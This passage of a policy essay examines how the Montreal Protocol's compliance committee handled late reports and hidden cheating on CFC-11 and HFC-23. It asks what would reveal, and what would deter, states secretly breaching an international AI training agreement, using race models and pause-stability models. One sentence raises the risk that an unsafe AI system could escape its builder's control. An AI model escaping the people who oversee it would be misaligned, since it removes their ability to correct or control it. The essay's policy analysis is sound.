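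The caseload is therefore weak evidence for the managerial view. Most known cases involve confusion, overwork or lack of money, as Chayes and Chayes would predict, but they would look much the same if deliberate cheating were common and well hidden.

In its early years, the committee did not deal with some suspected or proven deception. In 1995 some observers believed that Russia was already breaking the halon ban and supplying an illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia's own data showed that it was complying, and nobody could check them independently. The formal case therefore dealt only with the limits that Russia expected to miss from 1996. Around the same time, US customs officers found import documents that falsely described newly made chemicals as recycled. The United States dealt with this fraud itself, and the case was never on the committee's agenda. Much later, scientists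 discovered unreported emissions of CFC-11 by measuring the air.

The number of cases doesn't measure how well a procedure deters cheating. Victor pointed out that a procedure might go unused because it deters all violations or because it is too ineffective for anyone to bother using. One that is used often may be failing to deter violations, or it may be catching small problems before they grow.

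### Reports make some cheating detectable

The work on late reports is still more than clerical. In a 2024 decision published by UNEP, the parties agreed that late reporting "impedes the effective monitoring and assessment" of compliance. In July 2025, for example, the secretariat had no 2024 figures for Kazakhstan, so it couldn't tell whether the country was keeping to its plan of action. Some committee members hesitated to ask for the figures because the deadline was more than two months away, but the committee asked anyway.

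A government's report also gives others a figure to check against independent evidence. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. A text prepared for the parties' 2025 meeting, published by UNEP, included a request for more analysis of the gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries reported and those that scientists derived from atmospheric measurements. Without the reports, scientists could still have estimated the emissions, but they would have had no official figures to compare with their estimates.

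A government that files a false figure also has fewer excuses than one that files nothing. A government can blame a missing report on staff shortages, but it has to explain why a number it sent doesn't match the evidence. The explanation may still be innocent, particularly since the Montreal Protocol allows countries to send their best estimate when they have no actual data.

So this defence of reporting holds only where a committee can compare the reports with a second source. Without one, the committee knows only what governments have chosen to tell it, even if every report arrives on time.

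### Late declarations under an AI agreement

An AI agreement would produce similar cases of late or incomplete reports. A government might declare a new computing site several months late because the company running it was slow to provide figures, or send an incomplete incident report because engineers were still working out what went wrong. The ozone record suggests that most governments would eventually supply the missing information. Italy and the European Community had trouble with their data, which suggests that states with large AI industries would be late too.

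An incomplete incident report at least shows the other parties that something happened and where to ask questions, but an undeclared computing site may go unnoticed. Every Montreal party owes a report every year, so the secretariat knows which ones are missing. A duty to declare large computing sites applies only to governments that have them, so if a government leaves one out, nobody else may know that a declaration is due.

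A missing declaration may also conceal the breach itself. A government that secretly trains a model above an agreed limit can best hide it by keeping the site off the list of declared sites, because inspectors who rely on the list won't go there. A missing ozone report conceals less, since other countries' trade reports still cover some of the chemicals and many of them eventually reach the atmosphere, where they can be measured. Computation leaves no trace in the air, although a large site needs chips and electricity that somebody might notice.

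An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring every party to send a complete list each year, even if the list is empty. It would then be clear when a party had not reported, and leaving out a site would make its list inaccurate as well as incomplete. The Montreal secretariat's query about blank cells served the same purpose, because a country that confirms a zero has made a statement that could later prove false.

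The committee would still have to decide whether an omission was a mistake. If a government adds an omitted site before anyone asks, the committee can reasonably treat the omission as late reporting. If another country finds the site first, the committee needs to know what the site was used for. A reminder to complete the form could give the government time to remove the evidence.

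## Have these procedures caught hidden cheating?

The best-documented case of hidden cheating under the Montreal Protocol concerns CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Protocol banned almost all production worldwide from 2010, and governments reported almost none, but some factories kept making it. Scientists discovered this by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, and the Implementation Committee had no part in the discovery.

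### How the atmosphere gave away CFC-11

A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about half a century on average, so once production stops, the amount in the atmosphere should fall steadily. It fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US government's atmospheric research agency, and his colleagues reported this in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes since 2012, or about a quarter. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might have exaggerated the rise by up to a factor of two, but couldn't explain all of it. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators didn't fit the pattern, so new production was the most likely source.

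A global average can't show which country is responsible. To identify the country, scientists need a station downwind of the suspected source that measures the air many times a day. Air from the open ocean gives a background level, and air that has crossed an industrial region produces a spike above it. A transport model, a computer simulation driven by weather records, then traces each sample back over the previous days and calculates how much a tonne emitted at any given place would have added to the measured concentration.

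Suppose the model calculates that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from one province would have raised Tuesday's reading by 2 units, but the instrument recorded a rise of 10. The province might be emitting 5,000 tonnes, or some of the rise might come from another province on the same wind path. On Thursday the wind crosses only one of them, so that day's reading helps tell them apart. With thousands of samples taken under different winds, a computer can search for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the readings. The estimates are less certain for places farther from a station, and the method can't estimate emissions from places whose air rarely reaches one.

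In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They found that eastern China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions.

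By then investigators had found some of the users. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted in interviews to using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal substitute. The interviews identified companies, which air samples couldn't do, but they were a poor basis for estimating a national total, so the air samples were still needed to show how much gas was escaping.

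China's government inspected more than a thousand firms, closed illegal production sites and set up laboratories to test foam for the gas. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined an insulation company and sent its head to prison. Officials reported seizing tiny amounts compared with the thousands of tonnes in the atmospheric estimates, so either the inspectors missed most of the production or its owners shut it down before the inspectors arrived.

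Emissions nevertheless fell quickly. In 2021, Montzka and his co-authors reported that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 thousand, close to the level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported the same year that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes, which was 10 ± 3 thousand below the average for 2014–2017. Given the timing, exposure and policing likely caused much of the fall, although nobody can separate their effects.

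According to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) 2022 ozone assessment, scientists located the source of at least half of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, but gaps in the monitoring network were too large for them to tell whether all of the emissions had stopped. Montzka's 2021 paper estimates that the illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and equipment. Much of this will leak out over the coming decades.

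### Why there was no case against China

There is no public record of the Implementation Committee opening a case against China over CFC-11. The Meeting of the Parties adopted decisions on the emissions in 2018 and 2019, but did not find China in non-compliance in either one. It asked for research, which led to WMO's *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC 11* (2021), and urged all parties to make sure their bans remained effective.

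None of the usual triggers worked. China didn't report itself, no other government filed a complaint, and China's official figures showed nothing wrong. The secretariat could arguably have referred the matter based on the published science, but it would have had to accuse a large country using evidence from outside the reporting system. China treated the production as a crime by private firms, which raises a separate question about when a state is responsible for what private firms do.

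The problem was exposed and raised with China outside the non-compliance procedure. Scientists published the evidence, journalists and campaigners publicised it, and other governments questioned China at the treaty's meetings. China had also taken money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories, so the Fund's governing committee had grounds to ask how China was enforcing the closure.

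Defenders of the facilitative approach can reasonably say that China cooperated more readily because nobody had formally accused it. But China also had little reason to protect small foam companies that were breaking its own law. A government that had ordered the secret production would have reacted differently, and the CFC-11 case doesn't show how the treaty would handle that kind of cheating.

The Environmental Investigation Agency wrote in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025) that the affair revealed "major gaps" in how the Protocol monitors and verifies compliance. The parties have since discussed better licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree on a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

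### HFC-23, a gap that nobody has explained

The by-product HFC-23 is a harder case because the discrepancy has lasted about a decade. Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, in amounts equal to 1 to 4 percent of the HCFC-22 output. Under the Kigali Amendment, factories must destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", and by the end of 2023 that duty had applied for more than a year to every country that reported making HCFC-22.

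The Protocol's scientific panel set out the evidence in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). The atmospheric concentration of HFC-23 rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, equivalent to about 12 thousand tonnes across the whole atmosphere. HFC-23 lasts for more than two centuries, so only about 2 thousand tonnes more must have been emitted to replace the gas that broke down during the year. Together these give roughly 14 thousand tonnes of emissions, and the panel's full calculation gives 14.2 ± 0.7 thousand.

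Known sources explain only a small part of this. The Protocol's technology panel estimated their emissions at 1.6 to 3.7 thousand tonnes, after allowing for the destruction that countries reported, and chemical reactions in the air add at most 0.2 thousand. That leaves 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes unexplained. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even the low figure is equivalent to about 142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

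The two methods used to agree, differing by an average of only 0.7 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. Developing countries then reported destroying over 15 thousand tonnes more HFC-23 a year, yet emissions estimated from air measurements rose.

During the earlier period, many factories earned carbon credits for destroying the gas under a UN scheme that also verified the destruction. The market for those credits ended in 2015, just as the gap appeared. The technology panel called the timing a coincidence and any link speculative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). It is reasonable to suspect a link, since the factories lost their payment and their outside inspectors at the same time, but the timing doesn't prove one.

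The table compares emissions measured from the air with those that governments reported, in thousands of tonnes. The figures are from Montzka and colleagues and are for 2023, except north-western Europe's reported figure, which is for 2022.

| Region | Measured | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.9 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 0.23 ± 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Western Japan | 0.10 ± 0.07 | under 0.01 (all of Japan) |
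| North-western Europe | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Australia | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| North Korea | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.008 |

North Korea, the only party whose trade the others have suspended, reported a figure that matches the measurements, but several governments in good standing reported figures that don't. The amounts outside China are small. China generated 19.3 thousand tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, 79 percent of the reported world total, and its figures imply that about 5 percent escaped. If all the HFC-23 measured over eastern China came from the factories that generate it, at least 29 percent escaped. Measurements from a station in Guangzhou, in southern China, gave a consistent estimate for 2021–2022, so the result doesn't depend on foreign instruments alone.

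Factories may have destroyed less than they reported, or there may be a source that nobody has identified. The panel said its data couldn't distinguish between these, so none of this proves that anyone lied. The measurements also suggest that roughly half of the HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production is still being destroyed. The duty extends only to what is "practicable", so a government could admit the emissions and still deny a breach. Global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were 1.1 percent of HCFC-22 output, whereas the Multilateral Fund expects about 0.1 percent from compliant factories.

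More monitoring stations would help, because the regional estimates together cover only 43 percent of global emissions, leaving about 8 thousand tonnes that scientists can't place. No atmospheric estimates exist after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, but those five countries reported generating less than 2 thousand tonnes in total in 2023. If that is accurate, most of the unlocated gas must come from parts of China outside the stations' range or from sources that nobody has reported.

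The parties have mainly responded by asking for more studies. At the parties' November 2025 meeting, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed another update from the two panels. One delegation wanted it to cover the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that others objected to singling out a region, and the negotiators removed the phrase. The final text, in UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), invited countries that make HCFC-22 to explain, "on a voluntary basis", how they estimate their HFC-23 emissions.

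In a second decision, the parties gave the secretariat $100,000 to continue assessing sites for new stations in the monitoring network, with the voluntary participation of the countries concerned. Advisers had identified ten places. A year later in Kigali, the parties couldn't agree on arrangements for the countries that would host the stations and adopted no decision on monitoring. On HFC-23, they encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

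China's emissions were not among the Implementation Committee's cases in autumn 2025 or July 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) noted that almost all parties had met their first targets for HFCs. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reported a speech in which a Chinese vice-minister said that China had exceeded its own. Both statements can be true despite these emissions, because the targets limit the HFCs that countries deliberately produce and use, while a separate rule covers by-product emissions.

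Publicity may have helped here too. According to the environmental group NRDC, HFC-23 emissions began to decline after the gap came to light in 2020. Eastern China's emissions fell from 8.0 thousand tonnes in 2019 to 4.6 thousand in 2021, then rose to 5.6 thousand by 2023, although statistical uncertainty makes it hard to be sure the increase was real. The HFC-23 gap was still around three-quarters of its peak after eight years, whereas CFC-11 emissions were falling sharply seven years after they began to rise.

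### What would reveal a breach of an AI agreement?

In both cases the evidence came from a signal that the suspected state didn't control. Governments pay for most of the monitoring stations, but the gas crosses borders, several networks measure it, and other scientists can repeat the calculation. An AI agreement would have to rely on less direct signals.

A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so their sales records could show roughly how many exist and who first bought them. Tracking the chips after that is much harder. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Their central estimate was 140,000. With that much uncertainty, many large training runs could go undetected. Records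 would be even less useful for checking a state that makes its own chips, because that state would also keep the records.

Large computing sites need a lot of electricity and give off heat, which outsiders can sometimes detect. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, published thermal images showing 33 gas turbines running at xAI's site in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. This is probably the closest AI parallel to the CFC-11 discovery, since outsiders contradicted an official account with evidence that anyone could inspect.

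However, heat shows only that machines are running, not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A forbidden run also might not stand out. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40 percent of their peak speed, would take about 290 days to perform that many operations and would draw roughly 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial sites. Newer chips would need less power, and a government could divide the work between several buildings.

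**Whistleblowers.** An engineer can report what the machines were computing, which sales records and thermal images don't show. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, but both are too new to show how often they would expose a serious breach. Foam makers talked fairly freely about CFC-11 because its use was common in their trade. Staff on a secret government project would face prison or worse, so whistleblowers are least likely to come forward when a state is determined to cheat.

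**Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages may reveal a project that leaves no public trace, but other governments often can't check the claim. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to get around chip controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired a different, permitted chip. Outsiders couldn't determine who was right. A compliance committee would often be unable to verify such an accusation either, especially if the accuser were the suspect's main rival and refused to reveal its sources.

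On this evidence, none of the four could do alone what the air samples did for CFC-11, but together they could be more persuasive. For example, missing chips, an unexplained heat source and an engineer's account would be hard to dismiss if they all pointed to the same building.

Better detection still wouldn't guarantee that a committee opens a case. The ozone parties have had strong evidence about HFC-23 for years, but their committee hasn't taken it up, partly because no rule requires it to. An AI agreement could require its committee to open an inquiry, even if no government complains, whenever independent evidence contradicts a declaration by more than a set margin. Negotiators who wouldn't allow the words "Eastern China" in a request for a study would probably resist such a rule. It would be easier to agree on the rule before anyone knows whose declaration will be contradicted first.

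## Is cheating on an AI agreement more tempting than cheating on ozone controls?

Better monitoring makes cheating riskier, but a government also weighs what it could gain. Under the Montreal Protocol the gain was usually small, since a cheating country just kept using an old chemical instead of its replacement. A government that secretly trained a far more capable AI model than its rivals had might gain military and economic power, and might keep much of it after they found out. The ozone committee built its record mostly with countries that had little to gain from cheating, so its methods may not work on governments that could gain much more.

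### Why ozone cheating paid little

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, described the starting conditions for the Montreal Protocol as "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals that caused it cost little by comparison. The companies that made those chemicals were also best placed to make the replacements.

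The cost figures he relied on come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Sunstein (2008) reproduces them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1988 the agency expected the Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion (in 1985 dollars) and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. It expected the same cuts to cost the same amount if the United States acted alone, with benefits of $1,373 billion. Without controls, it projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165. Projections that far ahead are very uncertain, but the agency would have had to overestimate the benefits of acting alone about 65-fold for the cuts not to be worth their cost.

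On these figures, the United States would have hurt itself by cheating even if nobody noticed. Suppose every other country complied and American cuts added only a tenth as much benefit as they would have if the United States had acted alone. The United States would then have saved $21 billion by cheating and lost about $137 billion in health benefits.

A small country, by contrast, could save money by cheating at everyone else's expense, because its own emissions hardly affected its citizens' health. The same was true of a private firm, which is why Chinese foam makers kept buying CFC-11 long after the ban.

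Industry's interests also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, but the business was no longer very profitable. American consumers had turned against aerosol sprays, which left the industry with too many factories, and prices hadn't risen in real terms for more than a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition. Customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

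The substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals still needed work when the treaty was signed in 1987. Chemists had known the molecules for decades but had yet to test their toxicity and adapt factories and equipment to them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles mentioning 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with mentions of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987. The treaty then increased patents on them by about 400 percent in her main estimate, or 135 percent with another method. The first target, a 50 percent cut, was roughly what industry thought it could manage, and the research that followed made a complete ban affordable. As complying became cheaper, cheating became less attractive for most countries.

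*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, a study of the Montreal Protocol, estimated that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty, and that developing countries bore the greatest costs. The Multilateral Fund and the trade restrictions in Article 4 gave them reasons to join anyway. In a chapter of Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett explained that the aid covered what developing countries would lose by joining, while the trade rules penalized them for staying out. The threat of trade restrictions was believable because governments inside the treaty wanted to keep production from moving to countries outside it.

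### A simple model of the choice to cheat

A government that treats cheating as a gamble will cheat if

(1 − p)G + p(g − S) > 0

Here p is the chance of detection, G is the government's gain from an undetected breach, g is the part of that gain it keeps after detection, and S is the penalty, including any lost aid. The first term is the expected gain from escaping detection, and the second is the expected result of being caught. The payoff from complying is set to zero.

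Suppose a country could save 1 unit by using a banned refrigerant. Detection would end the saving (g = 0) and cost the country 3 units in aid and trade. If the chance of detection is one half, cheating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1, so the country complies. With that penalty, it would comply at any chance of detection above 25 percent. But if it had no aid or trade to lose, as was nearly true of North Korea, cheating with a one-half chance of detection would be worth +0.5.

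*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, with extensive verification because the two don't trust each other. Suppose that a secret training run would give one of them a decisive lead worth 100 units. Inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding it, but by then the cheater has a trained model and knows how to build another, so it keeps 50. With the same penalty of 3 as in the ozone example, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (50 − 3) = 52.3. Complying would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded about 61, roughly twenty times the ozone penalty.

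All these values are invented, but changing them one at a time reveals which matter most:

| Case | G | g | S | p | Value of cheating | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decisive AI lead | 100 | 50 | 3 | 0.9 | 52.3 | 61.1 |
| AI lead, better detection | 100 | 50 | 3 | 0.99 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| AI lead, cheater keeps nothing | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
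| AI lead, both changes | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Near-certain detection does little to deter a cheater that keeps half of its gain after being caught. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed g + (1 − p)G/p, where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain from undetected cheating, and g is the gain a caught cheater keeps. Better detection shrinks only the second term, so the penalty would have to exceed g even if inspectors caught every violation. Taking the gain away from caught cheaters helps much more, but a 10 percent chance of escaping with 100 units still outweighs a 90 percent chance of a penalty of 3. An AI agreement with modest penalties would therefore need both excellent detection and a way to make a secret model useless to the country that trained it.

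The model's chance of detection also has to mean the chance that somebody both finds the breach and acts on it. Scientists have measured unexplained HFC-23 for years, but no government has been penalized for it.

Negotiators might try to offset the remaining temptation with harsher penalties. Barrett warned that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, partly because they also hurt those who impose them. Cutting a leading AI power off from trade would be very expensive for its customers and suppliers. A smaller threat can sway even a powerful state if it gains little from breaking the rules. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, after the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs. The United States dropped its steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But protecting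 a steel industry for a few more years is worth far less than a decisive military advantage.

Whether penalties like the ozone treaty's would be enough for an AI agreement therefore depends heavily on the size of the gain from cheating, G. If a cheater keeps half of its gain and faces a 90 percent chance of detection, a penalty of 3 deters cheating when G is below about 5, but not when G is 100.

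### What the race models assume

Most formal work on AI competition began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking more risks. The winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains in restating the model. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety a little further than its rivals do.

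The strength of that temptation depends on the enmity between teams, which the model measures on a scale from zero, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to one, where a rival's safe win is worth nothing to it. If two evenly matched teams each take enough care to have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, each team's expected payoff is 0.8 with no enmity but only 0.4 with full enmity, because the other team wins half the time. The model works out what follows if teams regard AI as winner-take-all, but it doesn't establish that AI is.

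Each team also chooses its level of care only once, so it can't respond if a rival speeds up, and nobody inspects or punishes anyone. Under these assumptions, *Racing to the precipice* finds that teams become more dangerous when they know more about each other, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This finding isn't a good argument against inspections, because information works differently once teams can respond to what they learn. A team that exceeds an agreed pace then risks losing the other's restraint.

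Later models break the race into steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one, and the risk falls only on the developer that takes the unsafe steps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that somebody exposes an unsafe developer. Customers then refuse its product and it earns nothing from that round, so g, as used above, is zero. That assumption is reasonable for a company selling an unsafe product, but a government that trained a model for its own intelligence service wouldn't need customers.

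People don't always respond to risk as strongly as such models suggest they should. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on 341 participants in three groups, whose maximum personal risk from unsafe choices was 10, 60 or 90 percent. All three groups frequently chose the unsafe option, which offered more speed and a higher payoff. A game can't reproduce a government's caution when its country is at stake, or the political pressure on a leader whose rival is ahead. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that danger alone will keep people from racing.

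Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of an AI race is due to competition for the prize. In his model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms top human scientists. If they had to follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan attributes that difference to two causes. The companies compete for the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes.

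Those numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a think tank's worked example, then set the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. We therefore can't learn from the model whether they would race. Its more useful result is that the temptation disappears if every company publishes its discoveries at once, because nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the common pace. One company slowing down alone achieves much less.

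### Is the AI prize really winner-take-all?

The AI market in 2026 suggests that, at least for now, cheating on an AI agreement is no more tempting than cheating on ozone controls. The lead among publicly released models changed hands often, and models that anyone could download and run trailed the best ones by only a few months. A lead that can disappear within months is unlikely to be decisive. Competitors can hire the leader's staff, study its products and, once they know something is possible, repeat its methods.

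However, this evidence comes from open competition, where leaders lost their place because their competitors kept spending heavily to overtake them. Under an agreement to pause, the countries that complied would stop advancing while the cheater continued, and a secret project would publish nothing for them to copy. A cheater could therefore build a longer lead than any company has managed in open competition.

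A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Companies already use their models to write much of their code and to help with experiments. A better model helps its owner build the next one, so an early lead can grow. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that research with the same amount of computing power becomes ten times as fast between the point when AI automates programming and the point when it surpasses human scientists. In that scenario, a country moving at full speed takes 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

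A country can then stay six months behind the leader while the gap in their abilities widens. On Gan's assumptions, the gap starts at about 6 percent of the total distance. If the country follows the leader's path six months later, the gap is about 71 percent of that distance when the leader finishes, and the country faces a rival with far greater abilities.

The tenfold acceleration is an assumption, and there are reasons to expect less. Models can write code quickly, but researchers still need chips to run large experiments. Gan's model partly accounts for this, since quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. Knowledge also spreads from the leader to the follower. Gan attributes 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to this, although that figure also comes from fitting the model to a scenario.

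Gan uses the model to test whether the United States and China could keep to a pause. Each gains from the other's restraint but would like to advance in secret. The pause holds only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing while research is paused, so a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still if it broke the agreement at the start, but less than six if it did so two years later. In his example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

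If chips keep improving during an AI pause, the forbidden project becomes cheaper and quicker each year, whereas research under the ozone treaty made the banned chemicals easier to do without. Negotiators could counter the effect of better chips by limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, but Gan's example assumes that they don't.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether G is closer to 5 or to 100. Recent competition is evidence against treating every training run above a limit as a bid for world domination. But a government could be tempted to cheat without proof that a lead would be decisive. If it saw even a one-in-ten chance of gaining 100 and expected to gain nothing otherwise, its expected gain would be 10, enough to make cheating worthwhile at a penalty of 3.

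### When a state fears its own system

A secret AI project might also harm the country that runs it, because an unsafe system could escape its builder's control. The calculation so far has left out this risk. It could make AI resemble the ozone case more than ordinary arms competition does, because the United States had its own reason to cut CFCs, whether or not other countries would punish it for failing to.

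Suppose a successful secret project would bring the cheating country 100 units of benefit, and a disaster would do it 500 units of harm. If the project adds a 20 percent chance of disaster, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, and a government that agreed with those odds wouldn't want it even with no inspectors. At 5 percent, the expected value is +70. The project breaks even at about 17 percent, which is well within the range of informed estimates.

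A country tempted to cheat weighs only the danger that its own cheating would add. If a rival is going to build an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back won't protect the country, and it may prefer to get there first. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give way. Monitoring therefore deters cheating and also gives states that want to stop the evidence they need that others are stopping too.

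*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when shared danger is enough to produce restraint. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance their technology while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

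In a simple version, going faster than the safe speed carries the same risk of disaster each year. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and safety research moves at half that pace, keeping to the safe speed means giving up 5 percentage points of growth. Both companies are then better off at the safe speed than racing endlessly if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year. This only compares both companies racing with both keeping to the safe speed, and one company might still hope to pull ahead.

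When Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, they find three ranges of risk. At low risk, the companies race. At high risk, racing can't last, and restraint can hold without a government to enforce it. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier. So does patience, because a company that cares about later profits loses more in a disaster.

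Hidden progress makes restraint harder even between companies that fear the same disaster, because a company that can work for months before its rival sees any result can build a larger lead before the rival responds. The paper says its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but profit-maximising companies are a rough stand-in for governments. A company that loses a race can still earn money, while a government might regard losing as a threat to its survival.

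*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some governments might accept a risk of killing everyone if they saw losing the race as the only alternative. The danger also won't deter those who don't believe in it. The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A government whose experts put the chance of disaster at 5 percent may cheat on an agreement that another government, expecting 20 percent, would keep for its own protection.

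Joint safety research could narrow that disagreement and make restraint more valuable. In Gan's model of a pause, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if both countries do matching safety research and each can verify that the other is doing it. This is a form of help that leading AI powers might want, unlike money from a fund.

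## Can a facilitative procedure act fast enough for AI?

A state that breaks an AI agreement may get what it wanted within months, so any response has to come quickly. The environmental committees have rarely had to hurry. They are slow partly because of their rules, which AI negotiators could write differently, and partly because of governments that prefer to wait, which better drafting wouldn't change.

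### How long real cases took

The table divides each of three cases at the first formal step. The dates come from the treaty bodies' reports, except the date when the silent countries were named, which comes from UA.News.

| Case | Shortfall | First formal step | Strongest response | Time before first step | Time after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece (Kyoto) | First half of 2007 | Question reaches the committee, 31 December 2007 | Suspension from trading, 17 April 2008 | 6–12 months | 3.5 months |
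| Overdue climate plans (Paris) | 10 February 2025 | Committee opens cases, April 2025 | Decision to name three silent parties, September 2026 | 2 months | 17 months |
| North Korea (Montreal) | 2019, counted from the year's end | First caution, November 2020 | Trade suspension, November 2025 | 11 months | 59 months |

In North Korea's case, the annual reporting cycle explains only the first 11 of the 70 months, because the parties had the 2019 figures when they met in November 2020. They then chose to wait, giving the country until 2023 to carry out its plan, and the committee asked about the 2021 figures at five meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Some of this delay was deliberate, since a facilitative committee is supposed to give a plan time to work.

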